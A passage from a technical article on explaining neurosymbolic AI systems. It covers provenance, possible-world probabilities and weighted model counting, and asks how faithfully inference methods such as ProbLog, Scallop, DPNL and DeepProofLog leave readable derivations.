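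The causal effect is just as easy to adapt, by replacing the coin flips with the network's probabilities, which for the car were 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. If the light were certainly absent, the probability of stopping would be 0.2, and if it were certainly present, the probability would be 1. The effect of the light is therefore 0.8, and the effect of the pedestrian, calculated the same way, is only 0.1. For independent facts, these differences are exactly the derivatives that the logic program passes back to the network during training, so a system that can train this way can already rank its neural facts.

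### Answers that are missing

Provenance starts from a result, so it is a poor guide to results that did not appear. Meliou and colleagues give the example of a professor who wonders why a favourite student is not on the Dean's list. No derivation exists, so there is no tree to inspect. Why-not provenance starts instead from facts missing from the database. A missing fact is a cause if adding it, possibly with others, would make the answer appear. The fewer other facts it needs, the higher its responsibility.

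Responsibility is easier to compute for missing answers than for answers that are present. A rule with *m* conditions can lack at most *m* facts, so a missing fact never needs more than *m* − 1 others to produce the answer, and the calculation takes polynomial time. But someone must first supply the list of candidate facts. Meliou and colleagues take this list as given, and for a large database, a huge number of rows could have existed.

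A neurosymbolic program has such a list, because its concepts have a fixed set of possible values. If a user expected the sum 7, the candidates are the other digits that each image might show, and the network has already given each a probability. If she expected 19, the rule or her expectation must be wrong, because no two digits add up to 19.

Sometimes a result depends on the absence of a fact. A rule such as `go(X) :- not red_light(X), not pedestrian(X)` lets the car drive on because the system has found neither a red light nor a pedestrian. Definitions of lineage differ on what to record in such cases. Under Cui and colleagues' definition, the lineage of an item that is in one table and not in another contains the entire second table. Trio, a database system for uncertain data, records only the item from the first table and so omits the absence. *Responsibility Measures for Conjunctive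 Queries with Negation* (2026) extends the weighted sums of minimal witnesses to such rules by changing the definition of a minimal explanation.

All these methods can use only the concepts that the programmer provided. Suppose the car fails to stop for a fallen tree. A why-not analysis would return two causes, the absence of a red light and the absence of a pedestrian, each with the maximum responsibility of 1, because either a red light or a pedestrian would have made the car stop. The program has no symbol for a tree, so the tree cannot appear among the causes.

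## How many derivations become one probability

A provenance formula gives the conditions under which an answer holds. To compute the answer's probability from the formula, a neurosymbolic system has to combine the probabilities of all the neural facts in the formula, including those in derivations that nobody sees.

### Possible worlds

A possible world is one complete way in which the neural facts could turn out. The car's program has two neural facts, so there are four worlds. If the network gives 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian, and the two are independent, the worlds have these probabilities:

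| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Car stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | yes |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | yes |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | yes |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | no |

Nothing is uncertain within a world, so the rules apply as in an ordinary logic program. The success probability of a query is the total probability of the worlds in which the query can be proved. For `stop`, this is 0.18 + 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.92. Kimmig, Demoen and colleagues (2010), in *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog*, describe it as the chance that the query is provable in a randomly sampled program, where each uncertain fact is kept independently with its own probability.

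The same calculation works on the provenance formula. A model of a formula is an assignment of true and false that makes it true, and model counting means finding how many models there are. The formula red ∨ ped ("red light or pedestrian") has three. Weighted model counting adds up the models' probabilities instead of counting each as 1. Write *G* for the formula, *w* for a world and *p*_f for the probability of a neural fact *f*. The weighted model count is

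$$\mathrm{WMC}(G) = \sum_{w \,:\, G \text{ true in } w} \;\; \prod_{f \text{ true in } w} p_f \prod_{f \text{ false in } w} (1 - p_f)$$

For a concept with more than two values, such as a digit, each world contains one value and uses that value's probability.

### Why derivations don't add up

Adding the probabilities of the derivations, though much easier, overcounts any world that belongs to more than one of them. For the car, the sum is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, which is not a probability. The world with both a red light and a pedestrian belongs to both derivations, so the sum counts its probability of 0.18 twice. Subtracting 0.18 once gives 0.92. This case also has a shortcut, because the car drives on only if both facts are false. The probability of stopping is therefore 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92.

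Adding probabilities worked for the two digits because their derivations are mutually exclusive. Some older systems, such as PRISM, require mutually exclusive derivations in every program. ProbLog does not, because its developers wanted to search biological networks, where many routes between two points share links.

Correcting for the overlaps is hard when there are many derivations. One can subtract the overlap of every pair, add back that of every triple, and so on, but ten derivations need 1,023 terms. Kimmig and colleagues note that an earlier system using this method could reportedly handle about ten proofs, while a network with a few dozen links can easily have a million paths between two points.

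### From formula to circuit

ProbLog avoids double counting by branching. It picks a fact *f*, works out the probability of the formula once with *f* true and once with *f* false, and weights the two results:

$$P(G) = p_f \, P(G \text{ with } f \text{ true}) + (1 - p_f) \, P(G \text{ with } f \text{ false})$$

For the car, the system can first consider the red light. If there is a red light, the formula is true. If there isn't, the formula is true only if there is a pedestrian. The probability is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. In larger formulas, the system branches again on each remaining part until no undecided facts are left.

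The branching depends only on the formula, so a system can do it once and store the result as a circuit of additions and multiplications. This is called knowledge compilation. For each new image, the system evaluates the same circuit with the new probabilities. Kimmig and colleagues used binary decision diagrams, which store the branching compactly by merging identical parts, and could handle tens of thousands of proofs.

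The circuit can still become very large. A small game in *Explanations as Programs in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (Vidal, 2022) helps show why. Its program has two rules for `win`. One requires red and green, and the other requires blue and yellow. Each colour turns up independently, with probability 0.4 for red, 0.9 for green, 0.5 for blue and 0.6 for yellow.

If the compiler branches on `red` and `blue` before `green` and `yellow`, it has four different formulas left to handle: green or yellow, green alone, yellow alone, and false. With ten such rules it would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and each extra rule would double the number. If the compiler finishes one rule before it starts the next, ten rules need only twenty branching points. But for some formulas, every order leads to exponential growth. Weighted model counting is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any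 Boolean formula, so researchers don't expect to find a method that is always fast. In tests by Valentin and colleagues, ProbLog timed out when adding two seven-digit numbers.

A finished circuit faithfully records how the system computed the probability, but it is often a poor explanation. The small circuit for the car contains two cases: there is a red light, or there is no red light and there is a pedestrian. None of the rules contain the condition "there is no red light". The compiler added it to keep the cases apart, but a reader could easily mistake it for part of the reason to stop. If the compiler had started with the pedestrian, the cases would have been "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian but a red light", with the same total of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92. Vidal (2024), in *Explaining Explanations in Probabilistic Logic Programming*, makes a similar point about an inference method that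 splits proofs into non-overlapping cases. The split helps compute the probability, but it typically makes the trees huge and much less useful as explanations.

### The most likely explanation

In ProbLog, "explanation" is a technical term for a minimal set of probabilistic facts that, together with the rules, proves the query. These are the minimal witnesses of database theory. The explanation probability of a query is the probability of its most likely explanation. If *E*(*q*) is the set of all explanations of a query *q*, then

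$$P_x(q) = \max_{e \in E(q)} \; \prod_{f \in e} p_f$$

The explanation probability is much easier to find than the success probability because overlaps between proofs don't matter. A search can drop any unfinished proof as soon as its probability falls below that of the best complete proof so far. The explanation probability is never higher than the success probability, but sometimes they are close, as with the car (0.90 and 0.92). In an example from Kimmig and colleagues, a direct link between two nodes has probability 0.9 and a detour has 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the explanation probability is 0.9 and the success probability is 0.94.

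Other authors use "explanation" differently. *Exploiting the Rule Structure for Decision Making within the Independent Choice Logic* (2013) uses "the explanations" only for a set in which no two can be true in the same world. In the standard task called "most probable explanation", the explanation is a single complete world. In the game above, the best proof of `win` uses red and green and has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The most probable world in which the player wins contains green, blue and yellow but not red, and has probability 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.162. The best proof therefore relies on a fact that is false in that world. Vidal considers this a drawback of using worlds as explanations.

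### When the best derivation misleads

The best derivation can also be misleading when there are no overlaps. Suppose the digit network is unsure about two images. It reads the first as a 3, 4 or 5 with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the second as a 3, 4 or 2 with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. There are nine possible pairs:

| | Second is 3 (0.4) | Second is 4 (0.3) | Second is 2 (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
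| **First is 3 (0.4)** | sum 6: 0.16 | sum 7: 0.12 | sum 5: 0.12 |
| **First is 4 (0.3)** | sum 7: 0.12 | sum 8: 0.09 | sum 6: 0.09 |
| **First is 5 (0.3)** | sum 8: 0.12 | sum 9: 0.09 | sum 7: 0.09 |

Adding the cells for each sum gives 0.12 for 5, 0.25 for 6, 0.33 for 7, 0.21 for 8 and 0.09 for 9, so the system answers 7. But the most likely pair is (3, 3), with probability 0.16, and its sum is 6. The answer 7 has the highest probability because it combines the probabilities of three incompatible readings.

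A trace that shows only the most likely derivation of 7 would show either 3 + 4 or 4 + 3, depending on how the software breaks ties, because the two are equally likely. They assign different digits to both images. Each accounts for 0.12 of the 0.33 probability, or 36%, and assigns a 4 to an image for which the network gives 3 a higher probability.

Confirming one of the facts in a derivation can overturn its conclusion. Suppose the trace shows 3 + 4 = 7, and a reader looks at the first image and confirms that it is a 3. Once the system takes this into account, the probability of 6 rises to 0.4 and that of 7 falls to 0.3, so the answer changes to 6. This can't happen in a non-probabilistic proof, where confirming a premise only makes the conclusion safer.

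### What a probability needs

The derivation 3 + 4 = 7 fully explains why the sum is 7 if the digits are 3 and 4. It doesn't explain the probability of 0.33, which also depends on 4 + 3 and 5 + 2, or why the system chose 7 over 6, which also depends on the derivations of 6. To explain the probability, a trace would have to list all three derivations of 7 with their probabilities. To explain the choice, it would have to add at least the runner-up's two derivations, 3 + 3 at 0.16 and 4 + 2 at 0.09, and it would still be short enough to read.

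When derivations overlap, a display should give the probability they share as well as their separate probabilities. In the car example, the red light accounts for 0.90 of the 0.92, or 98%, and the pedestrian for 0.20, or 22%. These percentages add up to 120% because both include the 0.18 that the derivations share.

When there are too many derivations to list, a trace can show a few and state how much probability might be missing. *Lazy Explanation-Based Approximation for Probabilistic Logic Programming* (Renkens, Kimmig and De Raedt, 2015) presents a way to compute such limits. Any set of explanations for a query gives a lower bound on its probability, and any set of explanations for its negation gives an upper bound. For example, the explanation "no red light and no pedestrian" for not stopping has probability 0.08, so the car stops with probability at most 0.92. The bounds can remain far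 apart. Renkens and colleagues ran 500 queries on a biological network for up to 15 minutes each. The final bounds were less than 0.01 apart for 89 queries, but at least 0.25 apart for 139.

One derivation accounts for almost all of the final probability when the network is nearly certain of every fact in it. If a derivation uses *k* facts and each has a probability of at least 1 − ε, its probability is at least 1 − *k*ε, and all other derivations together can add no more than *k*ε. For example, if a derivation uses two digits and each has a probability of 0.99, the derivation has a probability of about 0.98, and the others can add at most 0.02.

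The probability of the best derivation depends as much on the number of facts as on the certainty of each. Adding two four-digit numbers takes eight images. If each digit has probability 0.99, the best derivation has probability 0.92, but at 0.9 per digit this falls to 0.43. People probably want explanations most when an answer looks wrong, which is also when the network's predictions are more likely to have been uncertain. Even when every fact is certain, one derivation may not give all the reasons, as in the example of the car that detects both a red light and a pedestrian.

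### Proposals for better explanations

Vidal argues that a good explanation in probabilistic logic programming should show the chain of inferences, leave out irrelevant facts, and be easy for non-experts to follow. Worlds fail the first two requirements, and proof trees tend to be too large for the third. In 2022 he proposed turning each proof into its own small program. The user marks some predicates as visible, and the method removes the intermediate steps that involve only hidden ones.

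In one of Vidal's examples, people smoke if they are stressed or if a smoker influences them. The most likely explanation for Carl's smoking is roughly that Bob influences him (0.3) and Bob smokes because he is stressed (0.8). Its probability is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. In a less likely explanation, at 0.024, Bob smokes because Ann, who is stressed, influences him. The two add up to 0.264, but the correct probability is 0.2448 because both can hold at once. This error is harder to spot than the 1.1 for the car because 0.264 is below 1. Vidal proves that running all the small programs together gives the correct probability, but a reader who sees them one by one still can't get it by adding their separate probabilities.

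Another problem, which Vidal addressed in 2024, is that rules with "not" can split a proof search into many branches. One of his programs models whether a person has covid. Someone is protected if they wear an FFP2 mask, or if they are vaccinated and not vulnerable. A person can be unprotected in so many ways that an ordinary proof search splits into twelve branches, or 144 for two people. Vidal combines these branches into a single logical expression, which keeps the proof to one branch. With some phrases supplied by the programmer, the system can then state in plain language that a person has covid because they had contact with someone who tested positive and were unprotected, meaning that they either had neither worn a mask nor been vaccinated, or had worn no mask and were vulnerable and not young.

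The program shows such proofs in order of probability. For this person, the first proof is their own positive test, at 0.9, and the second is the contact, at about 0.147. The proofs explain why the person might have covid, but they don't show how 0.9 and 0.147 combine into the overall probability of about 0.915. Vidal treats that calculation as a separate problem and passes it to an existing solver. In arguing for readability, Vidal also assumes that people find short rules easier than proof trees, which would need a test with readers.

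*Understanding ProbLog as Probabilistic Argumentation* (Toni, Potyka and colleagues, 2023) suggests a different format, which translates a ProbLog program into arguments that can attack each other. An argument is a derivation together with the assumptions it rests on, and another argument attacks it by establishing the opposite of one of those assumptions. For example, the car may drive on if it has found neither a red light nor a pedestrian. The argument for driving on assumes that there is no red light, and a detected red light attacks it. In each possible world only some arguments apply, and the success probability of a query is the total probability of the worlds in which at least one argument for it survives. Adding up the probabilities of the individual arguments gives only an upper limit on this total, for the same reason as with derivations.

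This format could show the case against an answer as well as the case for it, which would help people understand why a probability isn't higher. For now it is only a translation, and Toni and colleagues leave developing the explanations and testing whether they increase users' trust to future work. More recently, *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2026) extended a causal reading of logic programs to ProbLog, including interventions, in which one sets a fact by hand and looks at what follows.

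### What independence does to the number

The calculations so far have multiplied the probabilities of different concepts, which assumes they are independent: a pedestrian is equally likely with and without a red light. A derivation tree does not record this assumption, but the result can depend heavily on it. Without it, the network's outputs of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian are compatible with any probability of stopping from 0.90 to 1. The probability is 0.90 if pedestrians appear only when the light is red, and 1 if one is present whenever there is no red light. Assuming independence gives 0.92.

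The digit example is more sensitive to the independence assumption. Given the probabilities in the table's margins, the sum 7 can have any probability from 0 to 0.9, depending on how the two readings are related. If they are independent, it is 0.33. Independence is a reasonable assumption if someone paired the images at random, but less so if they come from one person whose 3s and 4s look alike. The three derivations of 7 would be the same in either case.

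Independence may also affect what the network learns. In *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) consider a network that sees a traffic light as both red and green, which a rule forbids. Sensible training would rule out that combination and leave open whether the light is red, green or off. But with independent predictions, the probability of obeying the rule is 1 − *P*(red) × *P*(green), which reaches 1 only if one of the colours has probability 0. Training therefore pushes the network to exclude a colour without any evidence about which one. They prove that, for every rule that isn't always true, independent predictions can satisfy it completely only by becoming certain about some of the concepts. So a network may look nearly certain, and a single derivation may seem to account for the whole probability, partly because of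 how the network was trained.

Researchers disagree about how serious this is. In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) dispute that independence causes the tendency to settle on one valid solution, and call that tendency "an artifact of improperly applying neurosymbolic AI". Their objection concerns the cause of the bias in training. Even if they are right, two independent yes-or-no predictions still can't express an even split between "only red" and "only green".

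A programmer can avoid the problem in this case by treating the colour as one concept with three values, just as the digit network treats the ten digits:

```
nn(m_light, [X], Colour, [red, green, off]) :: light(X, Colour).
```

The network can now give 0.5 to red and 0.5 to green, and "both" is impossible from the start. DeepProbLog assumes independence only for its basic random choices, and its rules can make concepts depend on each other through a shared cause. For the car, the shared cause could be a fact about whether the pedestrian signal is green, which would affect both the traffic light and the chance of someone crossing. The derivation would show this dependence. Marra and colleagues list the belief that symbolic concepts must be independent among the misconceptions about the field.

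According to *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025), the main reason for assuming independence is that it greatly simplifies the computation. For twenty yes-or-no concepts, an independent network outputs twenty probabilities, while a network that could represent every possible dependence would need one for each of about a million worlds. A mixture of several independent predictions is one compromise. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) instead models dependences between concepts with a diffusion process, which builds up the concepts in steps. Valentin and colleagues keep the independence assumption in DPNL and focus on computing the resulting probability faster.

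## Inference methods that shorten or skip the derivation

An exact system such as DeepProbLog collects every derivation of an answer and then compiles them into a circuit, so it can display any of them afterwards. Because this takes too long for many programs, developers have built systems that keep only a few derivations, replace them with random samples or a second neural network, or never construct any. All of these systems count as neurosymbolic, but some leave no derivation that a person could read.

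### Keeping only the best proofs

Scallop attaches a tag to every fact it derives. In its exact mode, the tag is a Boolean formula that, according to Li and colleagues, encodes the fact's full lineage. Its faster mode, top-k proofs, shortens the tags by keeping only the *k* most probable proofs each time a rule combines two tags. At the end, Scallop runs weighted model counting on the remaining proofs.

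In one Scallop example, the program searches a picture for a tall animal to the left of something else. One object has three proofs of being an animal, because it might be a giraffe (0.83), a tiger (0.08) or a wolf (0.02). It also has three proofs of being tall and to the left of something. Combining the two sets gives nine joint proofs. With *k* = 3, Scallop keeps the three most likely, which all involve the giraffe, and drops the other six.

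The facts in each proof that Scallop keeps are sufficient to derive the answer, but deleting the other proofs can change which answer has the highest probability. For the two uncertain digit images in the previous section, the exact probabilities were 0.33 for a sum of 7 and 0.25 for a sum of 6. With *k* = 1, the system would compare 0.12 for 7 with 0.16 for 6, and with *k* = 2, it would compare 0.24 with 0.25. It would answer 6 both times, and would need *k* = 3 to recover the exact probabilities. With *k* = 2, the trace could list every derivation of 6, but a reader could not tell from it that the system chose 6 because Scallop had deleted a derivation of 7.

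Deleting proofs halfway through can also distort the ones that remain. Suppose the car sounds its horn when it has to stop and there is a pedestrian:

```
horn(X) :- stop(X), pedestrian(X).
```

The network again gives 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian. With *k* = 1, Scallop keeps the red light as the only proof of `stop`. It then adds the pedestrian to get a proof of `horn` with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. But a pedestrian is enough to satisfy both conditions, so the best proof of `horn` uses the pedestrian alone and has probability 0.2. Scallop misses this proof because it has already discarded the pedestrian as a proof of `stop`. Someone reading the trace would wrongly conclude that the horn would stay silent at a green light.

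Li and colleagues say their method has formal guarantees on the size of the error, and count this among its advantages over beam search, a common heuristic that also keeps only the best few candidates. Valentin and colleagues, however, wrote in 2025 that such approximations "lack guarantees". In 2026 they wrote more precisely that *k* controls the number of proofs, while the error depends on how much probability the discarded proofs had. Both groups may be right, because the error can have a limit that the user can't set in advance. The same *k* may lose almost nothing on one query and most of the probability on the next.

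How much this matters depends on the task, as Naik, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *DOLPHIN*, found. Dolphin is a framework that runs the probability calculations of neurosymbolic programs on graphics processors. Its users can choose between two kinds of tag. The simpler tag is a single number. Dolphin multiplies these numbers for "and", adds them for "or" and caps the total at 1, which for the car gives 1 instead of 0.92. This leaves no proofs at all. The other tag stores up to *k* proofs. When the task was to add 5, 10 or 15 single digits, the simple numbers did better by 72 percentage points on average, because a few proofs cover too few of the ways to reach a sum. On handwritten arithmetic formulas, storing proofs did better by 42 points. So on digit addition, the field's standard example, the version with a readable record was much the worse of the two. (Even that version adds up the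 probabilities of its proofs and caps the total, so it would also give the car a 1.)

*Probabilistic Reasoning at Scale* (Tsamoura, Lee and Urbani, 2023) describes an engine that saves work without deleting proofs. The engine groups similar derivations of the same fact and stores them together in a graph, without writing out the whole formula. It still computes exact probabilities. In the paper's tests, it was often faster than Scallop, and it was the only engine that could compute all the probabilities for a benchmark of questions about images.

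### DPNL: searching without a formula

DPNL never builds a provenance formula, the usual record of lineage. Valentin and colleagues name this as one of the algorithm's main advantages in the same 2025 introduction where they promised a "clear lineage".

DPNL searches through partial assignments, in which some concepts have a value and the rest are still open. For each partial assignment *v*, it calls a function known as an oracle. The oracle returns 1 if every way of filling in the open concepts leads to the answer in question, 0 if none does, and "unknown" if it cannot tell. If the result is unknown, DPNL picks an open concept *k*, tries each of its values *y*, and weights the results by the network's probabilities:

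$$P(v) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the oracle returns 1} \\ 0 & \text{if the oracle returns 0} \\ \sum_y \pi_k(y \mid i)\, P(v \text{ with } x_k = y) & \text{if it returns unknown} \end{cases}$$

The search starts with no concept assigned a value. Valentin and colleagues prove that it ends with the exact probability if the oracle is always right when it returns 0 or 1, and always returns one of them once every concept has a value. An oracle that returns "unknown" too often slows the search but doesn't change the result.

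A simple oracle runs the program on the partial assignment and returns "unknown" as soon as the program tries to read an open concept. Another simple oracle, for logic programs without negation, attempts two proofs. It returns 1 if the query follows from the facts settled so far, and 0 if the query would not follow even with all the open facts true.

As an example, DPNL can compute the probability that two two-digit numbers add up to 63. The oracle in the 2025 paper adds digit by digit from the right. DPNL first fixes the two units digits, which can form 100 pairs. The oracle rejects 90 of them because their sum doesn't end in 3, and each rejection lets DPNL skip 100 possible pairs of tens digits. One of the ten remaining pairs is 8 and 5. They add up to 13, so a 1 carries over and the tens digits have to add up to 5, as 2 and 3 do in 28 + 35. In total, the oracle accepts 64 complete assignments,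 from 0 + 63 to 63 + 0, and DPNL adds up their probabilities. This takes 1,211 calls to the oracle, while checking every complete assignment would take 10,000.

The savings grow with the size of the problem. Using randomly generated digit probabilities, Valentin and colleagues found that DPNL could add numbers with seven or more digits, where ProbLog timed out. When they calculated the probability of a route between two points in a network with uncertain links, ProbLog was faster for networks of up to five points but timed out from seven points on, while DPNL finished with its stronger oracles. The provenance formula for this task lists every route without loops, and a fully connected network has 326 of these with seven points and 109,601 with ten.

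Training a digit network is harder because the system has to repeat the calculation for every example. DeepProbLog finished training on two-digit numbers but not on three-digit ones. Exact DPNL finished training on four-digit numbers, with 83% accuracy, but timed out on eight-digit ones.

### What DPNL could record

Only a probability remains when DPNL finishes. But each partial assignment that the oracle accepts is a sufficient condition for the answer, so a developer could have the system log these assignments. This is an inference from how the oracle works; Valentin and colleagues don't propose it.

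For the car, a search that starts with the traffic light would log two entries: "red light", with probability 0.90, and "no red light, pedestrian", with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Accepted assignments never overlap, so their probabilities add up to exactly 0.92. Like a compiled circuit, the log contains conditions such as "no red light" that come from the search, not the rules. For programs without negation, reducing each entry to a minimal witness would remove these conditions.

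A log would be more useful for some tasks than for others. In one DPNL experiment, the system uses a decision tree to identify a plant species from the margin, shape and texture of a leaf. The oracle can usually determine the species before all three features have a value, so most entries would be short and would omit irrelevant features. In the addition task, however, the oracle accepts only complete assignments. The log for a sum of 63 would have 64 entries, and for longer numbers a full log would bring back the huge list of witnesses that DPNL was designed to avoid.

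ApproxDPNL, a version of the algorithm that can stop early, would make a short log more informative. Like the method of Renkens and colleagues, it keeps bounds on the exact probability. The lower bound is the total probability of the assignments accepted so far, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those rejected. The gap between them is the total probability of the assignments not yet accepted or rejected. If the search stopped after accepting "red light" for the car, the bounds would be 0.90 and 1. A trace could then show the red light with a note that other reasons add at most 0.10, a figure the system does not provide with top-k proofs.

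These bounds can be far apart too. To train on four-digit additions, Valentin and colleagues let the search stop once the upper bound was at most 1.96 times the lower one. Accuracy fell by only about one percentage point, so this was good enough for training. But a trace with bounds of 0.45 and 0.88 would leave almost half of the probability unexplained. A system that has to justify individual answers would need a stricter limit, which would take more time to reach.

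### Samples and a network in place of the logic

Sampling methods randomly draw a value for each concept according to the network's probabilities and run the program on those values. ISED, one such method, uses many of these runs to estimate the gradients for training. The program can be a black box, since the method needs only its output.

Suppose a system used 100 samples to add the two uncertain digits. On average, 33 would add up to 7 and 25 to 6, but the counts vary, and 6s would outnumber 7s more than 10% of the time. If the system stores the samples, anyone can rerun them, and a trace made from them is faithful to those runs. Each run of a logic program also has a derivation, whereas the record for a black box contains only the sampled values and the output, with no rules connecting them.

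The missing derivations need not cost accuracy. On the leaf task, ISED and an older sampling method, REINFORCE, both reached about 80%, against 81% for exact DPNL. (A third sampling method, NASR, did no better than chance.)

A-NeSI trains a second neural network to predict the answer directly from the first network's probabilities, using artificial examples generated with the help of the symbolic program. After training, inference is very fast. On eight-digit additions, Valentin and colleagues measured 0.014 seconds per example for A-NeSI and 1.94 seconds for ApproxDPNL. Accuracy was similar, at 70% for A-NeSI and 72% for ApproxDPNL, though ApproxDPNL's varied widely between runs.

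The basic version of A-NeSI outputs only a prediction, and it replaces the part of the system that was supposed to be transparent with another neural network. A different version adds an explanation network, which proposes the possible world that best explains the prediction, such as a particular digit for every image. Running the program on this world is an easy way to check whether it leads to the predicted answer. If it does, the world and its derivation give a valid reason for the answer. But the check can't establish that the prediction network relied on anything similar, so this is closer to explaining a black box afterwards than to reading out its reasoning.

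### Rules that shape training and degrees of truth

With the semantic loss, the rules have no part in prediction. Suppose a network looks at a street and outputs three probabilities directly: 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.6 for the decision to stop. The rule says that the car stops exactly when there is a red light or a pedestrian. If the three outputs are independent, the probability that they obey the rule is 0.6 × 0.92 + 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.584. The semantic loss adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

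$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \lambda \log P(\text{rule holds})$$

λ sets how much the rule counts, and the second term is 0.54λ in the example. Training shrinks this penalty by making the outputs more consistent with each other. But nothing enforces the rule once the car is on the road, so the network can still output both a red light and a decision to drive on.

A developer could apply the rule to the reported concepts afterwards and display `stop(img)` with `red_light(img)` beneath it. This display would look just like a DeepProbLog trace, but it would describe a calculation the network never performed. The developer can honestly report only how often the network's outputs agree with the rule.

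Logic Tensor Networks calculate with the rules, but use degrees of truth instead of probabilities. They replace "and", "or" and "not" with differentiable arithmetic operations. Naik and colleagues describe the result as a measure of how well the network's outputs satisfy the logical constraints.

Fuzzy logic, the theory behind these operations, defines "or" in several ways. One definition gives *a* + *b* − *ab*, which for the car is 0.92, the same as the probability. Another takes the larger value, 0.9, and a third adds the values and caps the total at 1. The result can also depend on how a rule is worded. Under the first definition, "red light or red light" has a truth value of 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.99, although repeating a condition adds no information and its probability would stay at 0.9. In ordinary logic, equivalent programs can also have different provenance, but they give the same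 answer.

A trace of a Logic Tensor Network could show the whole formula with a degree of truth beside each part. This would represent the arithmetic faithfully, but it would not be a derivation of an answer. The degrees of truth are also not probabilities, so 0.99 would not mean a 99% chance.

### A system built to output proofs

Some developers have moved in the opposite direction and made proofs the main product. DeepProofLog, which Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues (2025), in *DeepProofLog*, introduced in November 2025, assigns probabilities to derivations instead of possible worlds. At any point in a proof there is a goal *G*, the list of statements still to prove, and each rule or fact that applies leads to a different next goal. A neural network represents every goal as a vector **e**, and the probability of moving from *G* to *G′* is

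$$p(G' \mid G) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{e}_G \cdot \mathbf{e}_{G'})}{\sum_{H} \exp(\mathbf{e}_G \cdot \mathbf{e}_H)}$$

where the sum runs over all possible next goals. The probability of a derivation is the product of its steps, and the score of a query is the sum over all its successful derivations. The prover follows one path at a time, so the derivations can't overlap, and a display could state exactly how much each contributes. But the probabilities have a different meaning. They describe how the prover is likely to behave, while ProbLog's describe how likely the facts are to be true.

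One of Jiao and colleagues' own examples casts doubt on their argument that the system's decisions are "fully interpretable" because each comes with a proof. Under the example's rule, a country lies in a region if one of its neighbours does. The rule proves that Italy is in Europe because Italy borders France, which is in Europe. It also proves that Turkey is in Europe, because Turkey borders Greece, but they treat this conclusion as false.

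Both proofs are valid and have the same form, but the system has to learn to give the first a high probability and the second a low one. It can do so because the network can also abandon a proof, with a probability that depends on the learned vectors. Comparing the two proofs doesn't show why the system gives one a higher probability. The trace is faithful to the steps the prover took, but the network computes the distinction between Italy and Turkey internally.

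The proofs also account for only part of the score. In the experiments on knowledge graphs (large collections of facts about how things are related), DeepProofLog learns an adjustment to the output of RotatE, a model that scores facts with learned vectors and no rules. The tests measured how high the correct answer ranked, with 1 as a perfect result. On a graph of family relationships, the adjustment raised the result from 0.968 to 0.986. On WN18RR, a graph of relations between word meanings, RotatE alone reached 0.833 and DeepProofLog 0.834. The proofs, however readable, probably had little influence on the WN18RR rankings.

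Digit addition has no such prior, and the network only has to recognise the digits. An exact version of DeepProofLog can train on pairs of 100-digit numbers, where the other systems in the comparison timed out, and it gets 38% of the sums completely right. Although the system is designed around proofs, there are too many here to list individually, so it merges derivations. For each position, it stores the total probability of each possible digit of the sum and each possible carry.

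### Rules extracted from a trained model

Neural LP and DRUM learn rules for knowledge graphs by gradient descent, whereas a person wrote the rules in all the systems so far. They assign weights to chains of relations, such as "the brother of a parent", and developers read the chains with the highest weights as rules. These rules look like a logic program, but they may not give the same answers as the model.

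The model adds up weights over all the paths it finds, whereas a logical rule needs only one path. Suppose the chain "has a colleague who lives in" has a weight of 0.3 as evidence for where someone lives, and we accept a conclusion when its score reaches 0.5. Ann has one colleague in Paris, so the model gives "Ann lives in Paris" a score of 0.3 and we reject it. Bob has two colleagues there, so his score is 0.6 and we accept. If a developer writes the chain as a rule, it places Ann in Paris, contrary to the model, but without that rule nothing accounts for Bob. A faithful rule would have to require at least two colleagues in the same city, which a simple chain of relations cannot express.

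Extracted rules therefore have to be both sound and complete before anyone treats them as an explanation. They are sound if the model accepts everything they derive, and complete if they derive everything the model accepts. The rule about colleagues is unsound because of Ann, but without it the rules are incomplete because of Bob. High accuracy on test data doesn't establish either property, because the model and the rules can be right about the same cases for different reasons.

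The table lists what each method leaves behind.

| Method | What computes the answer | Record at the end | What a trace is faithful to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact circuits (DeepProbLog) | all derivations | provenance formula and circuit | the whole symbolic calculation |
| Grouped derivations (Tsamoura and colleagues) | all derivations, stored together | a compact graph | the whole symbolic calculation |
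| Scallop, top-k proofs | the best *k* proofs at each step | up to *k* proofs | the shortened calculation |
| Dolphin, simple numbers | sums and products | a number for each derived fact | the arithmetic only |
| DPNL | a search over partial assignments | a probability; accepted assignments if logged | the whole calculation, if logged |
| ApproxDPNL | part of the same search | two bounds; accepted assignments if logged | the part searched, with a limit on the rest |
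| Sampling | runs on random assignments | the samples, if stored | those runs |
| A-NeSI | a second neural network | a prediction, sometimes with a proposed world | the program, if the world passes the check, but not the prediction network |
| Semantic loss | the network alone | no derivation | nothing, since the rules play no part in prediction |
| Logic Tensor Networks | fuzzy arithmetic | a degree of truth for each part of the formula | the arithmetic, but not a probability |
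| DeepProofLog | a neural policy that chooses proof steps | proofs with probabilities | the steps, but not the reasons for choosing them |
| Neural LP, DRUM | weighted sums over paths | rules extracted from the weights | the model, if the rules are sound and complete |

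## Whether the symbols in a trace mean what they say

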